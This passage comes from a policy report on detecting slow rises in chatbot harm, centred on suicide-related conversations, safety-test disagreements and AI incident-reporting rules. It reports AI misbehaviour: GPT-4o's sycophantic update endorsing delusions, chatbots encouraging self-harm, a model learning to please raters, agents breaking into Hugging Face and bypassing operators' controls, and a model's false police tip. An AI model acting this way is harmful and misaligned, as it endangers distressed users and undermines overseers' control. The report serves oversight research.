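OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Raine had died two weeks earlier, so the update can't have contributed to his death.

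OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the new model. Automated test results looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that it was "slightly off", mostly because of its tone, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy and no test measured it. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

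The user trial was a weak check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind that OpenAI had just added to its training signals. A model that learns to please the people who leave ratings will naturally do well in a trial that counts ratings. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied at Anthropic had a similar weakness.

OpenAI saw that something was wrong within about two days of the release. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. The shift in the model's behavior was sudden and affected ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million. If the same shift had taken a year, each month's model would have seemed about as agreeable as the last. OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in the restored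 version "for a while".

### One million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how often suicide comes up in ChatGPT. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users.

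In surveys, about 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product as popular as ChatGPT will have many such users. The weekly figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT made a million people suicidal. It also depends on how often people use the product. If users start talking to ChatGPT every day instead of once a week, more of them will mention suicidal thoughts in a given week, even if no more of them have such thoughts.

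OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. This estimate uses a wider case definition that includes implicit signs, so it isn't the 0.15% figure converted to a per-message rate. The company warned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures a lot, and that its later figures might not be comparable.

OpenAI also reported that inadequate responses about self-harm had become 65% less frequent. To calculate that, it must have estimated the rate before and after its changes, but it published neither estimate.

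No company seems to have published a newer prevalence figure. OpenAI's February 2026 update gives a new number of weekly users, over 900 million, but doesn't update the 0.15%. Mengesha and colleagues note that Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* gives only test scores.

### A monitoring question and five possible answers

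Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish a trend from figures like these. Their method starts with a four-part monitoring question. For this harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

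The analyst then estimates exposure and the number of harmful conversations separately for two periods. A direct count from an authoritative source is best. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, then asks experts, and gives up if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The trends in exposure and in the rate of harm together give a trajectory.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Rate of harm |
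|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain to tell | Too uncertain to tell |

To estimate exposure, the researchers calculated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed 0.15% of these users had an at-risk conversation each week. To estimate harm, they used the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

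| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per at-risk conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |

The database matches look alarming mainly because they include safety tests, summaries, duplicates and general stories as well as individual cases. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for 2025, six were about individual people, three were safety tests and three summarised many cases at once. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Individual cases therefore tripled in both databases, as at-risk conversations did, but with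 so few cases the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within those ranges and classified 58.6% of the draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating. A rough calculation from those error ranges alone gives about 82% mitigating, 4% unclassifiable and 14% escalating, so the researchers' software must apply some further rule. In both sets of results, mitigating is about six times as likely as escalating.

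The harm is labelled "mitigating" even though its estimated total rose by two-thirds. The researchers warn that the label doesn't indicate scale and should always appear alongside the estimates.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The error ranges don't cover the assumptions behind the estimates. The researchers applied the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to every week of both years, so their estimate can't show a rise in the share of users at risk. That share probably did rise, because in May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much "even a year ago".

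The share of bad responses is just as doubtful. It comes from tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard, and the company states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 60% used for early 2024 is the rate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not release until May of that year. The researchers kept the figure at 60% until July 2025, so the estimate does not reflect any effect of the sycophantic update that April.

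Each row of the table changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the number of harmful conversations per week per million weekly users.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations, 2024 to 2025 | Per at-risk conversation | Per million users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 to 4 million | 60% to 33% | 900 to 500 |
| Only 0.05% of users were at risk in 2024 | 0.8 to 4 million | 60% to 33% | 300 to 500 |
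| 30% of responses were bad in 2024 | 1.2 to 4 million | 30% to 33% | 450 to 500 |
| Other companies' chatbots never improved | 2.4 to 5.3 million | 60% to 44% | 900 to 660 |
| GPT-5 improved only as much as clinicians judged | 2.4 to 5.1 million | 60% to 42% | 900 to 640 |

The second row barely affects the published verdict, because a smaller share of users at risk reduces harm and exposure equally. But harmful conversations per user now rise by two-thirds, and they would have risen if the 2024 share of users at risk was below about 0.083%. Whether the harm escalated therefore depends on whether it is measured per at-risk conversation or per user. Harm per at-risk conversation is the right measure of how well a chatbot treats people in distress, but it would miss a chatbot that made more of its users suicidal, because those users would count as extra exposure.

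In the third row, the published verdict changes. With the same error ranges as before, escalating becomes somewhat more likely than mitigating, at about 54% versus 39%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 30% or 60% is closer to the truth for 2024, or whether both are far too high.

The rate still falls in the fourth row, which assumes that other companies had 40% of users in late 2025. It also falls in the fifth row, which uses OpenAI's own panel of clinicians. They found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on hard conversations about self-harm. The improvement in the published estimate is much larger, at 87% (from 60% to 8%).

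Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. Under the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations rose from roughly 130,000 in January 2024 to 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December 2025. The annual totals show only a steady increase. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

None of these estimates separates teenagers from adults, although most of the best-known deaths were of teenagers. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. A separate estimate for teenagers could easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

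### Why the safety tests disagree

Anthropic's test results show how much the share of bad responses depends on the test. The company put two versions of Claude through three tests on suicide and self-harm. The last test asked each version to continue real conversations that an older version of Claude had sometimes handled badly.

| Test | Bad responses, Opus 4.1 | Bad responses, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
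| One message showing clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| A longer conversation | 44% | 14% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 64% | 9% |

The newer model did better every time, but the improvement ranged from twofold to sevenfold. If Mengesha and colleagues had taken their figures from single messages, they would have found far less harm in total and probably a much smaller fall in the rate.

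Tests can also disagree about whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. The technology news site DIGIT describes an outside study in which GPT-5 produced harmful content 53% of the time. GPT-5 continued "risky conversations" 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's clinicians, as noted, preferred GPT-5. The outside study may have used an earlier version of GPT-5, but the two evaluations also seem to define a bad response differently. The outside study appears to count continuing a risky conversation as a failure, while one of OpenAI's published examples of a good reply to a frightened, delusional user includes the words "Let's keep talking."

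*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. Many of their answers would pass a test for harmful content but fail one that required a referral.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, reports different results for simulated and real users. In a test where another model plays a distressed user through a long conversation, the share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

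OpenAI didn't give the size of that trial, but it could easily have been big enough. Suppose 2% of replies to messages about self-harm are inadequate. To detect a rise to 3%, the company would need about 3,800 such messages in each group. These make up 0.05% of all messages, so each group would need about 7.6 million messages in total, well under a day's traffic for ChatGPT. The simulated users may have been harder to handle than most real ones. If so, real users who behave like them could still be worse off, and an average would hide it. A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the next model was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, but again gave no rate for ordinary use.

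In a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that people typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. That is encouraging, but it could mislead, because company logs can't show whether those people felt better the next day.

### What an observer could have known at the end of 2024

Suppose someone had asked in December 2024 whether this harm was increasing.

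| Source | What it could have told them |
|---|---|
| News and lawsuits | Two deaths, in Belgium and Florida, and neither involved ChatGPT |
| AI Incident Database | At most two matching US cases that year |
| OECD monitor | At most eight matching entries, with one individual death |
| National death statistics | Nothing |
| Published user numbers | ChatGPT had more than doubled in a year, to about 300 million weekly users |
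| User ratings | Little, since people often like agreeable answers |
| Companies' logs | Potentially both the rate and the trend, but no company had published them |

News reports were enough to show that the harm existed and deserved monitoring, but they drew attention to small companion apps when far more people were talking to ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues' method would have returned "unclassifiable", because the prevalence figure and test results it needs didn't appear until October 2025.

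The most helpful single number would have been the share of weekly users who, in ordinary use, had a conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 0.15% figure alone would have shown only how many people were at risk, and a test score alone only how ChatGPT treated them. The share, published every quarter with the same case definition, would have shown a rise if more users were at risk or if ChatGPT treated them worse.

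OpenAI had enough users to measure it. If 1 user in 10,000 had such a conversation each week, a random sample of a million users would contain about 100 such users, and a 50% rise would be clear in the next sample. Classifier errors would make the result less reliable, and even clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses, so people would have to check a sample of the cases each time.

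## Who is monitoring, and what the rules require them to report

OpenAI voluntarily published its October 2025 estimates of suicidal conversations. Outsiders may not learn whether such harms are increasing unless companies keep measuring them and are required to report the results.

### What surveys show about monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who build, use and test AI systems what stops them from monitoring those systems well. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they ran three workshops in spring 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and a larger group of 157. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, and the team also reviewed 87 papers.

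The participants said they lacked trusted standards and methods. They often didn't know what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked odd. A slow rise in harm would be especially hard to see because they had no agreed way to set a baseline or decide how large a departure from it should prompt a review, and they found long-term tracking a burden. One of the papers includes the question of how incident reports could capture a harm spread across thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

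The workshops can't show how common these problems are, because nobody counted the organisations that had a baseline. People who attend a workshop on monitoring also probably work for organisations that monitor more than most.

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five were vague about it. Eight offered rewards to people who report flaws. The comparison didn't cover tracking the rate of a harm over time, so it can't show whether companies do this. Companies may also do more than they publish. Automated monitoring misses a lot, though. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

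Even in medicine, where a regulator reviews many AI tools before they go on sale, plans for monitoring them after release are uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found such plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. A company can monitor without a plan, or write one and ignore it, so 9% is a poor estimate of how many tools are monitored. According to the paper, existing monitoring is often manual, sporadic and reactive. The paper covers tools that diagnose or predict illness, but not chatbots.

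Investors might also hope to learn about harms from company filings. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies, then searched each company's filings from the following 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence of it | 3 |
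| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Extending the search to 24 months turned up no further disclosures of the first two kinds. The seven disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large financial effects or formal legal action, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, so the lack of disclosures doesn't mean that they broke the law. The sample also excludes private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that a slow harm is unlikely to appear in a filing before it costs the company money or leads to legal action.

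### What the rules cover

The table compares the main AI rules with American drug-safety rules, which were written with weak signals in mind.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Can many minor events trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Sometimes, mainly for discrimination |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Sometimes, as above |
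| EU Digital Services Act | The calendar, or a major new feature | Every year, and before the feature launches | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |
| US drug-safety rules | A serious, unexpected side effect; the calendar for the rest | 15 days; then quarterly or yearly | Yes |

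### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. A slow rise in harm ought to show up in this data, but the article doesn't require companies to routinely send the results to a regulator.

Article 73 requires companies to report only serious incidents. These are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 to report a death and 15 for most other cases. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

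Many small events could together meet the fundamental-rights test. Suppose a hiring tool passes 30% of applicants from the ethnic majority and 27% of equally qualified applicants from a minority. The pattern may be illegal discrimination even though no single rejection looks wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need records of about 3,500 applicants from each group, including their ethnicity. The duty to report would arise only after somebody had analyzed those records.

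The test is harder to meet for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A death might qualify if the company accepts that the chatbot contributed to it, but a doubling in the rate of bad advice would not by itself.

It's unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both articles as applying to the product group since 2 August 2026, but it is hard to say which products belong to that group until the definition applies.

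Guidance is also late. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and according to the think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it has not yet published its final guidance on serious incidents.

The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption is poorly suited to slow harms, which can develop without a design change. For example, a hiring tool can become less fair because different people start applying.

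Ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category. Article 55 instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This duty already applies, but it relies on the same idea of a serious incident.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from their design and use, such as risks to public health, children and users' mental well-being. They must do this every year, even if no single event was serious. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

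Of the AI-related rules in the table, this is the only one under which a feature that made many users slightly lonelier would clearly be relevant. If the law had applied to Facebook in Myanmar, the company would have had to consider the risk of violence before any particular post led to a death.

However, the law doesn't require a platform to measure a harm with the same case definition every year. A company can describe a risk and list its safeguards without publishing a rate, and readers then can't tell whether the harm has grown. A rise that begins just after one assessment may also not be assessed for another year.

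The 2026 amendments make these assessments the starting point for examining AI built into a large platform. But the amendments let authorities use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform's yearly assessment showed a worrying trend in its chatbot, the AI Office might have to request the same evidence again.

### California and New York

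California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with, or loss of control of a model; some kinds of deception by a model that increase catastrophic risk; and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations over a year, the deaths would not count as a single incident.

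New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, originally had its own definition of what companies must report, but legislators replaced it with California's. The act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, but companies still don't have to report a harm that never meets the definition.

Even a dramatic event may not have to be reported. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published that September.

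The federal government has taken a broader approach, though so far mostly through voluntary guidance. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes October guidance on agents that take significant actions nobody asked for and bypass their operators' controls. The guidance includes near misses, which could be useful precursors to track. But it applies to training and testing, so it doesn't cover a gradual rise in harm to chatbot users.

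A shorter deadline also can't reduce the time a company takes to notice a problem, because the deadline runs only from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic took nearly twelve weeks to tell Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, and Hoefer reports that the company detected the tip only in late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay by about a week.

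### How drug regulators handle minor reports

American drug companies have 15 days to report a serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't mention. They must also send the FDA periodic reports that include and analyze the other side effects they hear about, even minor ones. These are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. European periodic reports also include an estimate of how many patients took the drug.

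The drug safety reporting system handles both problems that the state AI laws leave open, because minor events reach the regulator and someone has to review them together on a fixed date. It still depends on people reporting side effects, and few did so for Vioxx until it was too late.

The FDA once had a more direct rule that required companies to report promptly if a known serious side effect became more frequent. It dropped the requirement in 1997 after finding that the reports did little to identify safety problems in time. Companies were calculating frequency largely from voluntary reports, which can increase because of publicity even when the side effect hasn't become more common. In clinical trials, where researchers know how many people took the drug, companies must still report within 15 days an important rise in the rate of a serious suspected side effect.

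The EU's 2017 medical device regulation comes closest to a rule for slow harms. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents, even non-serious ones, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers must specify in advance how they will test for an increase and over what period. The rule can cover an AI tool sold to diagnose disease, but it usually doesn't cover a general chatbot, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

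AI companies could probably follow such a rule more reliably than most device makers, because they can sample their own logs instead of waiting for complaints. Someone outside the company would still need to check the expected frequency, because if the company sets it too high, the harm can grow for a long time before it counts as an increase.

### Targets for detection time

Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies set targets for mean time to detection, the average time between an incident's start and its discovery. Missing a target could trigger an outside audit. They accept that harms with no clear beginning will take longer to detect, but want companies to set targets for those too.

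But the average includes only incidents that somebody has found. Suppose a company finds nine incidents after two days each, then searches its old logs and finds one that began 200 days earlier. Its average rises from 2 days to about 22. A company that never searched its old logs would keep the better average of 2 days.

A company could test itself more fairly by secretly adding artificial cases to its monitoring data at a slowly rising rate and measuring how long its analysts take to notice. The test would cover only the kinds of harm someone had thought to simulate.

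Another of the guidelines recommends updating baselines regularly, for example every month or quarter, and after major changes to the system. This could make a slow rise harder to detect, because each new baseline may include part of the rise. The company should therefore also keep an older baseline and compare new results with both.

Sidhu and colleagues' reporting form has separate fields for the date an incident started and the date someone detected it, and lets the reporter mark either as an estimate. With enough completed forms, a regulator could see which harms take longest to find, among those that companies find.

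### Investigations and smaller models

GovAI, a think tank, recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of serious cases, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The data rules may matter most for slow harms, because investigators could use preserved samples to reconstruct a trend. One participant in the NIST workshops noted that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which are of little use for following a trend.

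Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law applies only to models that take a great deal of money and computing power to train. They would base coverage on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls. These criteria make sense for slow harms too, because a small companion app can do a lot of damage without a frontier model.

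They also want reports from every company in the chain between a model's developer and its users. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may never see the conversations in which the model does harm, but the companies that build products with it can. If the developer, the app maker and the user all report the same event, though, it will be recorded three times. A regulator would need a way to match these reports, or the number of recorded harms would rise just because more companies had joined the system.

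### Objections to wider reporting

Monitoring can invade people's privacy. Rao and colleagues describe how timestamps and details of activity could identify a user even after a company removes the name. This is a good reason not to send regulators whole conversations, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. A regulator can follow a rate using the number of cases, the number of conversations sampled and the classifier's error rates. Totals for small groups still need care, because a count of one or two may identify somebody.

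Privacy rules can also prevent companies from detecting a harm. For example, a company can't find ethnic discrimination without some information about ethnicity. The 2026 EU amendments therefore allow more companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

The burden of monitoring depends mainly on the company's size. If staff read 500 flagged conversations a month and spend five minutes on each, the work takes about 42 hours, which is trivial for OpenAI but could strain a company with three employees. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned the cost of computing and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. It would be reasonable to let small companies report less often or have a shared service do the sampling for them.

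If every minor event needed its own form, a regulator would receive more forms than it could read. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would generate nearly 28 million forms a year at the rate Sharma and colleagues found for conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. Quarterly totals would be enough to detect a rise, and the regulator could check them by asking for a random sample of cases.

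Companies' incentive not to look for harms is harder to deal with. A company that searches its logs and finds a growing harm may have to report it, and lawyers can use the report to show what the company knew and when. Hoefer describes this as a disadvantage of candid reporting. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early. But if the protection also covered liability for the harm itself, it could leave injured people with no remedy.

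Requiring the measurement would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, because a company could no longer avoid a duty that way. It could still choose a narrow case definition or a classifier that misses most cases, so an outside auditor would have to check both.
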